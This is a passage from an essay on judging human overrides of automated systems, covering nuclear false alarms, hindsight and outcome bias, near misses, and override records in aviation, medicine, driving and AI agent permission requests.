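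A reassuring verdict on the past would not automatically apply to the present. Podvig's view of 1983 relies heavily on the Soviet plan to wait for explosions before retaliating, but Russia's 2020 doctrine and its 2024 revision mention using nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data about a missile launch. He notes that this may be partly a bluff. If it is not, he expects false alarms to become more dangerous. He also considers relations between Russia and the United States worse than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

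Russian archives could settle several of the factual questions. B-59's log and Savitsky's report to the navy might show whether he ordered the torpedo readied. Records of the leadership's secure network for 25 January 1995 would show whether anyone activated the briefcases. The General Staff's log from the 1983 alarm would be most useful if it recorded when officers began to doubt the alarm. Those who doubted it before Petrov's assessment reached them were an independent check, but those who doubted it only afterwards may have been relying on him. The report of the commission that investigated the alarm might also include this information.

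Historians could learn more from the American records, which cover a series of alarms. For each alarm, they could note who first doubted the warning and what information that person used, then count how often a second check relied on a separate source. This would provide an estimate of the shared risk in peacetime, based on ordinary alarms as well as famous ones. It would not show how the same officers would have behaved in October 1962.

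## How knowing the outcome changes the verdict on a decision

Even with complete archives, historians would judge the nuclear alarms already knowing that no war followed. Psychologists have studied the effects of such knowledge since the 1970s and distinguish two errors. **Outcome bias** is judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. **Hindsight bias** is believing, once you know the outcome, that it was more predictable than it was.

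Outcome bias changes how people judge a decision once they know its result, while hindsight bias makes them overestimate how predictable that result was. A hospital reviewer might accept that nobody could have foreseen a patient's death and still mark the surgeon down for it. Another reviewer might try to judge the surgeon only on what she knew at the time, but overestimate how much she knew because the death makes the warning signs look obvious. The second reviewer is harder to correct because he is already following the right rule.

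### Judging what was predictable

Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, as part of his doctoral research at the Hebrew University. In the best known, students read about an unfamiliar conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The essay *Hindsight bias*, on the GreaterWrong site, describes four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups each read that a different ending had happened, and a fifth group did not learn the ending.

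Students in the fifth group gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent on average, while students who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. The other outcomes also received higher probabilities from students who believed they had happened: 38 percent instead of 21 for a Gurkha victory, 48 instead of 32 for a stalemate without a settlement, and 27 instead of 12 for a stalemate with a settlement, the least expected ending.

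Some of this rise could be reasonable. A student who knows little about the Gurkhas learns something about their strength from hearing that they won. Fischhoff therefore ran a second version, which asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still gave higher probabilities to the ending they had read about, so asking people to set the outcome aside does not work very well.

According to the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), researchers had written more than 800 papers on the bias and had found it in settings that include labour disputes and medical diagnosis. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the original experiment, two of which failed. Seda and colleagues, who made one of the failed attempts, concluded in 2025 that the experiment has low replicability. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective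 and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated Fischhoff's second version with 890 people and did find the bias. They also asked 608 people how likely a scientific result was to recur. Those who knew the result thought it more likely to recur, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size in any particular case is uncertain.

The effect of knowing the outcome is especially hard to measure outside the laboratory. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake that killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Six days earlier, a group of scientists and an official had met to assess the risk. In 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for manslaughter because they had not warned the public. The book attributes the verdict to hindsight, but hindsight may not fully explain it.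 Prosecutors accused the group of reassuring residents without good grounds, which would have been a mistake even if no earthquake had followed. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence.

### Judging the person who decided

Outcome bias appears even when judges know everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates rated other people's decisions about medical treatment or monetary gambles. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and increase his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Students rated the decision once after reading that the operation had succeeded and once after reading that the man had died.

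In Baron and Hershey's studies, students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. Across the studies, they also rated the decision-maker as more competent or were more willing to let that person decide for them. When asked, the students generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings changed anyway.

The gambles answer one possible defense of the students, that a death might suggest a careless surgeon, because skill cannot affect how a gamble turns out. Students also rated the thinking as better when the option the person had *not* chosen turned out badly, so judges respond to the counterfactual as well as to what happened. With an override, nobody observes the counterfactual, so whoever tells the story can make the decision look better by supplying a terrible one.

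The first of these studies had only 20 participants, each of whom saw both good and bad outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people recruited online, showed each of them only one outcome, and found the bias again. This design is closer to real life, where newspaper readers and members of an inquiry see only one outcome. It also removes a check on the bias, because people who rate the same decision twice may notice that their ratings are inconsistent.

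### How people learn from near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that people often count near misses as successes, and so take them as evidence of safety rather than as warnings.

In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager who had a near miss received about the same ratings as the one who succeeded, and both were rated much higher than the one who failed. Any organisation that promotes people on such ratings will reward managers who take risks and happen to avoid failure.

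The second set of studies tested what people do after learning of near misses. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover mission in which the wheels might fail. All of them saw the same failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often.

Taking more risk after a near miss might have been sensible, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose engineers think a wheel's chance of failing in a storm is equally likely to be 5 or 50 percent, which averages 27.5 percent. If the wheel survives one storm, the 5 percent figure becomes more likely and the average falls to about 20 percent. But if the engineers already know from hundreds of tests that the risk is 10 percent, one more survival should barely change their estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation and found that it did not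 fit well, because participants with near-miss information took more risk because they felt safer, without necessarily thinking that failure was less probable.

The same researchers and a colleague later found that near misses do not always have this effect. In Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that *did not happen* underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that *almost happened* took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of experience of the hazard.

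The researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. Their article on PreventionWeb, a disaster-prevention site, gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. Its owner can conclude that the house is safe or that the hillside is dangerous. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, points out that these are mostly two ways of seeing the same event, and that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

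A famous override can also be read in both ways. Petrov's override might show that the Soviet system was resilient because it included a person who could catch the computer's mistake, or that it was vulnerable because he was there only to cover for a sick colleague. Someone who takes the first lesson may decide that a human at the console is enough protection, while someone who takes the second will want to fix the satellites as well.

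Pilots make similar judgments. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study by Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey of a common and often fatal mistake, in which a pilot flying by sight enters cloud or fog. They gave 142 pilots fictional accounts of people who took off in doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The accounts all began the same way, but in one the flight was uneventful, in another the pilot entered cloud and turned back, and in a third the pilot entered cloud and crashed.

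The 142 pilots thought that pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than pilots whose flights were uneventful, although all had taken off into the same conditions. They rated pilots who turned back much like those whose flights were uneventful. Turning back safely in cloud takes some skill, so it may deserve a little credit, but it does not make the decision to take off any better.

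Walmsley and Gilbey tested hindsight bias on another 62 pilots, who first estimated the chances of each ending for three planned flights. Ten days later, the pilots learned how the flights had ended and tried to recall their estimates. For flights that ended safely or in a crash, they remembered giving the actual ending a higher probability than they had. The participants mostly flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline captains might do better.

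Years after learning that the alarm was false, Petrov still recalled thinking that night that the chance it was real was about 50/50. Hindsight bias would normally have led him to remember being surer that it was false. His memory therefore suggests he really was uncertain, unless years of interviews had encouraged him to make the night more dramatic.

### Experts and what almost happened

Historians also judge what might have been, and their theories influence those judgments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998) and later work. He asked specialists in history and world politics how strongly they held certain theories, then gave them counterfactuals that threatened those theories.

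One theory was that when a state becomes too powerful, others unite against it, which implies that Hitler was bound to fail. A threatening counterfactual was that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept attacking British airbases and radar stations. An expert could resist in three ways:

- deny that the different decision could have happened;
- deny that it would have led to the claimed result;
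- concede both but insist that history would soon have returned to its course.

Experts committed to a theory used all three defences more than others did. They used the last most often and the first least often.

The experts rejected claims that another outcome had almost happened when those claims threatened their theories, but accepted them when they excused a failed forecast. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. When it lost power instead, they tended to point out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa argued that it would have done so without two exceptional leaders, de Klerk and Mandela.

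The pattern was strongest among people with a high **need for closure**, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Tetlock measured it with a short questionnaire. He also scored how readily the experts combined conflicting causes in a written answer about twentieth-century violence, and the two measures mostly agreed.

None of this shows that the experts were wrong. An expert might hold a theory because the counterfactuals against it are weak, and the 1991 coup might really have come close to succeeding. But experts who defended failed forecasts in this way tended not to lower their confidence afterwards. If every failed forecast counts as nearly right, no forecast can count against the theory behind it.

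Both sides of the dispute over the nuclear near misses can use these defences. Someone who trusts deterrence can concede that Petrov might have confirmed the alarm but insist that his superiors would have caught the error. Someone who has long predicted an accidental war can treat every false alarm as a prediction that almost came true. The argument about Petrov's superiors has the same form as the experts' favourite defence, but evidence supports it, so the resemblance alone should not count against it.

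Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist, tested a possible remedy in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They asked experts to estimate, for each day of the Cuban missile crisis, the probability that it would end peacefully or violently. Experts who first considered specific ways events might have gone differently thought a violent ending remained possible until later in the crisis than the others did. So did experts who thought up alternative endings and divided them into more and more detailed versions. Experts with a low need for closure changed their estimates most.

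The exercise reduced hindsight bias but led experts to give too much weight to each detailed scenario, because such scenarios are vivid. For example, an expert might put the chance of a violent ending at 20 percent and of a peaceful one at 80. If she then splits the violent ending into an air strike, an invasion, a clash at sea and an accidental launch, and gives each 10 percent, the violent endings add up to 40 percent and her total to 120. Experts with a low need for closure were more prone to this inconsistency than those with a high need for closure.

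An expert who never imagines other endings will probably overestimate how inevitable the real one was, while an expert who imagines many may overestimate the probability of each. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100 percent would expose the second expert's contradiction, but it would not show which number to reduce.

### Why prevention earns little credit

People who prevent a danger from arising leave nothing for anyone to judge. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, a 2001 article by Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, describes companies whose managers responded to poor results by pressing people to work harder, which left less time for maintenance and improvement. Problems multiplied, and the workers who solved them in a crisis became heroes, while those who could have prevented them seemed to contribute little.

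The psychological findings help explain this. Baron and Hershey's students thought better of a choice when the rejected option turned out badly. Everyone can picture the bad alternative to a rescue, but a quiet fix has no visible alternative. AIHA compares the safety specialist's position to that of someone who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away when there aren't any elephants. If the precaution works, it looks unnecessary. Hindsight bias makes this worse, since a year without accidents soon seems to have been safe all along.

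In 1983, Petrov judged a Soviet alarm to be false. The next year, engineers apparently added a satellite in a different orbit, which made it less likely that sunlight would cause another false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that there would have been a serious false alarm every five years without the added satellite and one every fifty years with it. Over thirty years, the engineers would have prevented between five and six. They may well have removed more danger than Petrov did, but no one can identify the alarms they prevented.

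This also creates a bad incentive. An engineer who neglects a system and then saves it at the last minute will often look better than one who keeps it in good order. An organisation that honours overrides without asking why they were necessary could end up with more emergencies.

### One decision in two worlds

If an operator sees what Petrov saw and dismisses the alarm, his decision is equally good whether the alarm is false or the missiles are real, because his evidence and reasoning are the same. The verdicts would still be very different, and critics in either case could cite the same facts to support theirs.

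| What the operator knew | If the alarm was false | If the attack was real |
|---|---|---|
| The computer reported only five missiles | Nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles | He assumed that the enemy would follow his training manual |
| The report had the highest reliability rating | A rating that high was suspicious | The system could not have warned him more clearly |
| The system was new and had given false alarms | He knew its weaknesses | His crew had checked it and found no fault |
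| Radar had not confirmed the launch | He had no confirmation | Radar could not yet have seen the missiles |

Every remark in the table is fair. Hindsight bias affects which column seems obvious, and outcome bias turns that column into praise or blame.

Suppose the evidence left a 5 percent chance that the attack was real, and 100 operators in separate worlds all dismissed the alarm. On average, 95 would be right and five would be catastrophically wrong. Whether dismissing it was wise depends on the 5 percent and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so the answer is the same for all 100. A reviewer can be sure of treating them equally only by rating the decision before learning the outcome.

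The survivors' stories would also mislead the 95 themselves, who might each conclude that their judgment was sound and that they should trust it next time. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that many of them would feel safer than before, although the alarm had shown that their warning system could fail.

### When outcomes are evidence of skill

Ignoring outcomes altogether would be a mistake. Baron and Hershey's students had all the information that the decision-maker had, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Reviewers of real overrides rarely have all that information. A nurse may overrule a monitor because a patient "looks wrong" and be unable to explain what she noticed. If the patient then collapses, that is some evidence that she noticed something real.

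How strongly a result counts as evidence of skill depends on how often less skilled people would have had the same result. Suppose a skilled operator decides correctly 95 percent of the time and a poor one 80 percent, and the operator we are watching is equally likely to be either. One correct decision raises the probability that she is skilled only from 50 to 54 percent, because poor operators are usually right as well. One wrong decision lowers it to 20 percent. Bad outcomes therefore deserve more weight than good ones here, although a single mistake is far from proof that she is a poor operator. After 20 correct decisions the odds are about 31 to 1 that she is skilled, and after 19 correct and one wrong they are more than 6 to 1.

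This calculation assumes that we can tell which decisions were correct and that operators face comparable cases. If the best doctors take the sickest patients, their results may look worse than those of mediocre colleagues. The calculation also needs a complete record, which inquiries rarely provide.

A record of dismissed warnings can't reveal skill, however long it is, if every warning was false. An officer who studies each missile warning carefully and would recognise a real attack has the same perfect record as one who dismisses every warning without looking. Realistic drills would distinguish the two, but only if the officers could not tell the drills from real warnings. Such drills risk setting off a false alarm. By most accounts, the NORAD alarm of November 1979 began when exercise data got into the live system.

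## What aviation, medicine and driving records count

Airlines, hospitals and companies that test automated cars keep organised records of people departing from machines and rules, far larger than the record of nuclear alarms. These records were mostly designed to find hazards or supervise a technology, not to learn whether overrides do more good than harm. As a result, some count overrides but omit the outcomes, while others contain little except bad outcomes.

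### Voluntary reports from pilots

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it confidential accounts of events they think put safety at risk. They sent 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and have sent more than two million since the system began.

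Even so, nobody can use these reports to calculate how often anything happens. The FAA advises against using them to determine distributions or trends, because people report only some events and staff do not investigate most of the accounts. The accounts can also be inaccurate, since even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the system's early years to 8,841 a month in 2023 because more people know about the system and can easily report online, not because flying became 22 times as dangerous.

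The FAA encourages reporting by generally waiving fines and licence suspensions for people who break a rule inadvertently and tell NASA within ten days. Overrides are deliberate, so a pilot who chose to ignore a procedure and regretted it has less reason to report it than one who drifted off her assigned altitude by accident.

ASRS leaves out accidents, so it misses the most harmful overrides. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, ASRS staff pass any report about an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Analysts pick out the reports that deserve closer study, and fewer than 20 percent of all reports reach the searchable database.

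None of this matters much for finding hazards. In 2023, for example, ASRS forwarded a warning about markings and signs at Los Angeles airport. The airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to make out in bad weather, without needing to know how many pilots had been confused.

NASA also tried to measure incident rates directly, by surveying pilots about how much they had flown and how many safety incidents they had experienced. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that many of the answers to both questions were implausibly large. Pilots had also rounded their figures, as people do when they can't remember exactly. The Academies advised against using the survey to measure rates or trends, as Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*.

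### What observers see on ordinary flights

Some airlines send trained observers to sit in the cockpit during normal flights and note any problems and how the crew handles them. These line observations include uneventful flights, which voluntary reports leave out. In the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a joint group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots analysed these observations. It found that aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20 percent of normal flights, and bad weather on almost 60 percent.

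Pilots usually handle a malfunction by following a checklist, so most of these cases are not overrides. Sometimes no checklist fits, and occasionally the automation itself is at fault. In August 2005, software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 north-west of Perth allowed data from a sensor with a known fault to reach the autopilot and the main flight computer. The aircraft's manuals gave the crew no specific instructions for the upset that followed.

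The working group's figures on landings come closer to measuring overrides of a rule. Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon an unstable approach, such as one that is too fast or too high, and go around for another attempt. In the observations, 97 percent of crews with an unstable approach landed anyway. Of all unstable approaches, 87 percent ended in a landing within all normal limits, and another 10 percent ended in a safe landing outside some limit, such as touching down slightly too far along the runway. The other 3 percent of crews went around, and 98 percent of those go-arounds exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

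The rule exists to prevent rare crashes, and observers do not see enough flights to count those. These figures therefore cannot show that pilots do better to ignore the rule, though they seem to at face value. If one unstable approach in 10,000 ended in a crash, someone who watched 1,000 of them would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no crashes. The crews who went around may also have had the worst approaches. Still, this is one of the few records that contain many overrides after which nothing happened.

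Automatically recorded data cover far more flights. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), cites an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Only 12.4 percent kept fully to the height limits and course of the published arrival route. The tracks do not show why the others deviated. A pilot may have been avoiding a storm, or a controller may have offered a shortcut. Holbrook and colleagues concluded that researchers also have to ask the people involved.

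They also found that the databases have codes for threats and errors but none for recoveries, which observers describe, if at all, in free text. Pilots and controllers told them that people saw little reason to report such behaviour because adapting to everyday disturbances was part of the job. The existing classifications also tend to rate behaviour as good or bad according to its outcome, which builds outcome bias into the data before anyone analyses them.

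Flight recordings can also show problems that crews prevented. Holbrook and colleagues searched them for moments when a crew was heading for a problem and acted early to avoid it. On one flight, the pilots reset their target speed in time to keep from being too fast at 1,000 feet.

### 157,000 interventions for each accident

A NASA team used the 20 percent figure to argue that pilots do far more good than harm. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, presents the team's calculation. Worldwide, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident between 2007 and 2016. If pilots intervened on 20 percent of them, they intervened about 126,000 times per accident. The article gives a higher figure, more than 157,000 for every accident to which human error contributed. The two figures are consistent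 if human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents, the upper end of the range that Holbrook and colleagues cite.

The comparison is lopsided, because it counts every intervention, whatever it achieved, but only those errors that ended in an accident. Pilots also make many errors that do no harm, and they handle many malfunctions that would not have caused a crash. The useful quantity is the share of interventions that prevented an accident:

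accidents prevented per human-error accident = 157,000 × share of interventions that prevented one.

If one in 1,000 malfunctions would have led to an accident without a pilot, pilots prevented 157 accidents for each one to which an error contributed. If the share is one in a million, they prevented about 0.16, fewer than their errors contributed to. The numbers are equal at a share of one in 157,000. The true share could easily be higher than that, since some malfunctions would be fatal without a pilot, but the observations include no estimate of it.

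The 20 percent is also not comparable with the working group's figure for accidents, because observers note every malfunction that poses a threat, while investigators name only those that helped cause the accident. Investigators found malfunctions to be a factor in 15 percent of the accidents the group reviewed, and comparing the two figures would seem to imply that a malfunction makes a flight slightly safer.

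*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, examined 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented a worse outcome. Because the cases were chosen for that reason, they cannot show how often pilots succeed. The study's comparison of five accidents in which aircraft lost both engines is more informative about what crews contribute, since the emergencies were similar and the outcomes differed, but five cases are too few to give a rate.

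### Following a machine that is wrong

Accident files do contain many missed overrides. In roughly a quarter of the accidents that the working group reviewed, pilots had been overconfident in the automation, and some had been reluctant to step in. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts similar cases from Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had followed the system's threat classification although they had seen that the system was unreliable.

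Neither source shows how often people fail to override when they should, because successful overrides rarely produce an accident file. An experimenter can measure this by planting an error and counting how many people follow it. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) did this in a simulator in *Electronic Checklists*. Jovchevski and colleagues report that when an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, 75 percent of pilots complied, although other instruments contradicted the advice, compared with 25 percent who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

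In this study, both the denominator and the right answer are known. The pilots with a traditional checklist also provide a rough counterfactual, because their error rate indicates how many pilots would have made the mistake without automation. Automation appears to have added 50 percentage points to that rate.

The exact figures call for some caution. Three crews out of four and one out of four would give the same percentages, and chance could easily explain a gap between groups that small, though almost certainly not between groups of 40. An experiment in which the checklist is always wrong also cannot measure how often crews reject good advice.

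Later work found the same tendency in medicine. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which wrong suggestions from an AI system made readers at every level of experience less accurate. The less experienced readers were more likely to follow the AI. But a 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more likely than others to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag.

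Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never check the contrary evidence from people who see it and still defer to the machine. Both errors count as missed overrides, but they need different remedies. Someone who did not look may need more time or a clearer display, while someone who looked and deferred trusted the system too much.

### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, hospital software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is wrong. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often after entering a reason. The software logs each alert, so researchers know how many appeared and how many were overridden.

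*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In these studies, clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of alerts, and reviewers judged 29 to 100 percent of those overrides appropriate. The ranges are wide mostly because hospitals and kinds of alert differ. Software that warns about trivial risks will have a high override rate even if its users are careful.

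To judge whether an override was appropriate, a pharmacist or doctor usually reads the patient's record and applies criteria that the researchers set in advance. For an allergy alert, the reviewer may check whether the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) found that prescribers overrode about 73 percent of the most common alerts and that about 60 percent of the overrides were appropriate. Reviewers judged 98 percent of overrides of duplicate-drug warnings appropriate, but only about 2 percent of overrides of advice to change a drug because of the patient's kidney function.

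These percentages measure how often reviewers agreed with the clinician, not whether the override made a difference, and most studies did not track harm to patients. Wong and colleagues (2018) did track it in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*. They reviewed 2,448 overrides and judged 81.6 percent appropriate. Actual or potential injuries from the drug followed 16.5 percent of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7 percent of the appropriate ones.

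This is good evidence that the reviewers' judgments reflect real differences in risk. But there were more than four times as many appropriate overrides as inappropriate ones, so the percentages imply about 74 injuries or potential injuries after inappropriate overrides and about 55, more than two-fifths of the total, after appropriate ones. Some of the 55 probably came from drugs that the patients needed, and those patients might have done worse without them.

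The studies also leave out the doctors who obeyed the alert. A doctor who gives up the best drug because of a needless warning should have overridden it, but her decision counts only as an accepted alert, and reviewers seldom read the patient's file.

### Drivers who take over

California's Department of Motor Vehicles produced the best-known count of people taking control from automated cars. Under rules that took effect in 2014, companies testing these cars on public roads had to report their mileage and **disengagements** each year, and describe the cause of each disengagement. The rules defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode because the technology failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately.

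Journalists and companies soon used the reports to rank the companies by miles per disengagement, but that figure does not measure safety. Each company had to decide which takeovers safety had required. A company that told its drivers to step in at the first sign of trouble would report more takeovers than one that told them to wait, although its testing was probably safer. Downtown streets also produce more takeovers per mile than empty suburban roads, so a company could improve its figure by testing somewhere easier.

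The count also doesn't show what the takeover achieved. A driver may have prevented a collision or taken over from a car that was about to stop by itself, and the company would report one disengagement either way. Engineers can sometimes rerun the moment in simulation to find out. If a driver should have taken over but didn't, the event would not count as a disengagement, though companies had to report any resulting collision separately.

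In 2025 the department proposed replacing the annual count with reports of more specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck in traffic. A company would find it harder to improve these figures by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, although it could still do so by choosing easier roads.

Investigations of crashes in privately owned cars have the opposite weakness. The American road safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). These are probably missed overrides, but the regulator did not publish how many times attentive drivers took over and avoided a crash.

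Missed overrides that cause no harm are rarely recorded. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 email in which Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, admitted that he had driven past his exits while using Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls. These lapses were recorded only because he was testing the system himself. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more alerts for inattentive drivers through a software update. To know how well the update worked, the regulator would need to know how often drivers failed to step in before and after it, including when nothing went wrong.

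### What AI systems will have to log

The EU's AI Act will require some records of this kind. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies and regulators can trace risks. Companies must normally keep these logs for at least six months. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, generally within 15 days. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

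Neither article requires a company to count how often people overruled its system. The Act specifies what logs must contain mainly for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. For other systems, a company could meet the logging requirement without recording whether the person agreed with the output.

The incident reports will over-represent failures even more strongly. A hospital may well have a serious incident to report if someone accepts a dangerous recommendation and the patient dies, but it has none if someone overrules the recommendation and the patient is fine. Regulators could therefore receive many reports of missed and harmful overrides and almost none of rescues, unless they also ask companies for the logs.

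Some AI developers already publish how often people refuse an AI system's proposals. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. The other 7 percent are overrides, but the figure does not show whether the refused actions would have done damage. Users may approve so often because most requests are sensible or because they have stopped reading them.

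In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, also from 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in more often while the agent works. Someone who counted only refused requests would miss many of their overrides.

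### The records compared

The last column of the table shows the denominator a researcher could use, which is often the number of flights or miles rather than the number of occasions to override. "Mixed" means the record includes such cases but does not separate them from other results.

| Record | Rescues | Harmful overrides | Overrides without effect | Missed overrides | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
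| NASA's voluntary reports | Some, unverified | Some, but no accidents | Few | Some, unverified | None |
| Line observations | Mixed, in free text | Minor ones | Mixed, but many | Minor ones | Flights observed |
| Accident investigations | Only if an accident still happened | Yes | No | Yes | Flights flown |
| Drug-alert studies | Mixed | Mixed; a few studies track injuries | Mixed | No | Alerts shown |
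| California takeover reports | Mixed | Mixed; collisions reported separately | Mixed | Only as collisions | Miles driven |
| Autopilot crash investigations | No | Few | No | Yes, after crashes | None |
| Simulated checklist | Yes | No, because the advice was always wrong | No | Yes | Pilots tested |
| EU incident reports | No | Yes, if the harm was serious | No | Yes, if the harm was serious | None, unless regulators obtain the logs |
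| Requests from AI agents | Mixed, as refusals | Mixed, as refusals | Mixed, as refusals | Hidden among approvals | Requests made |

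## Estimating what would have happened without the override

A hospital could log every override and follow every patient and still not know whether the overrides helped, because it could not observe how those patients would have done if their doctors had accepted the computer's advice. Researchers can estimate this in several ways, but each relies on an assumption that can fail, and almost all of them need many similar cases.

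### When a decision hides its own test

Suppose a risk score recommends releasing a defendant before trial, but the judge overrides it and jails him. He commits no crime while in jail, and the court's records look the same whether she prevented a crime or detained a harmless man for months. If she had instead released someone the score recommended holding, the court would soon have learned whether he was arrested again.

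This is the problem of **selective labels**, in which the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome (the "label" used to check a prediction). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a small-loan company. When loan officers approved an applicant whom an algorithm would have refused, the company later saw whether the borrower repaid, but when they refused an applicant whom the algorithm would have approved, there was no loan to repay.

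Because of this problem, judges who are too lenient hear about their mistakes, sometimes from the newspapers, while judges who are too strict almost never do. A court that rated judges by their visible mistakes would push them towards jailing more people.

One simple remedy is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption in a 2024 study of sentencing in Virginia. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that the assumption ignores anything the judge noticed that the score left out. If judges tend to jail people who threaten a witness in court, those people are probably more dangerous than their scores suggest, and the estimate of their risk will be too low.

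Doctors who treat people in a coma after a cardiac arrest face a harder version of the problem. If they expect a patient never to recover, they and the family may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death doesn't show that the prognosis was right, because the patient would have died even if it was wrong. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, or 57 percent, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because life support was withdrawn or limited or another fatal event, such as organ failure, intervened.

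Three to five specialists had read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues compared computer models on the 1,068 patients with known outcomes and on the 1,429 without. Two of the models ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well. Given one patient who recovered and one who did not, each model gave the higher probability to the one who recovered about 88 percent of the time. But for the patients with unknown outcomes, one model's probabilities differed from the specialists' average by 41 percentage points and the other's by only 5.

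The second model is not necessarily better. Its probabilities for the known patients were much less accurate, and the specialists were also guessing and may have shared the pessimism that led their colleagues to stop treatment.

When a doctor overrides a bleak computer prognosis and continues treatment, the patient's outcome gives evidence about whether the prognosis was right. That evidence is lost if the doctor accepts the prognosis and withdraws treatment. In bail decisions, the evidence is lost when a judge overrides a "release" score, because no one sees what the defendant would have done if released. If every doctor accepted bleak prognoses, a model could be badly wrong about some patients for decades without anyone finding out.

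### Randomly showing the recommendation

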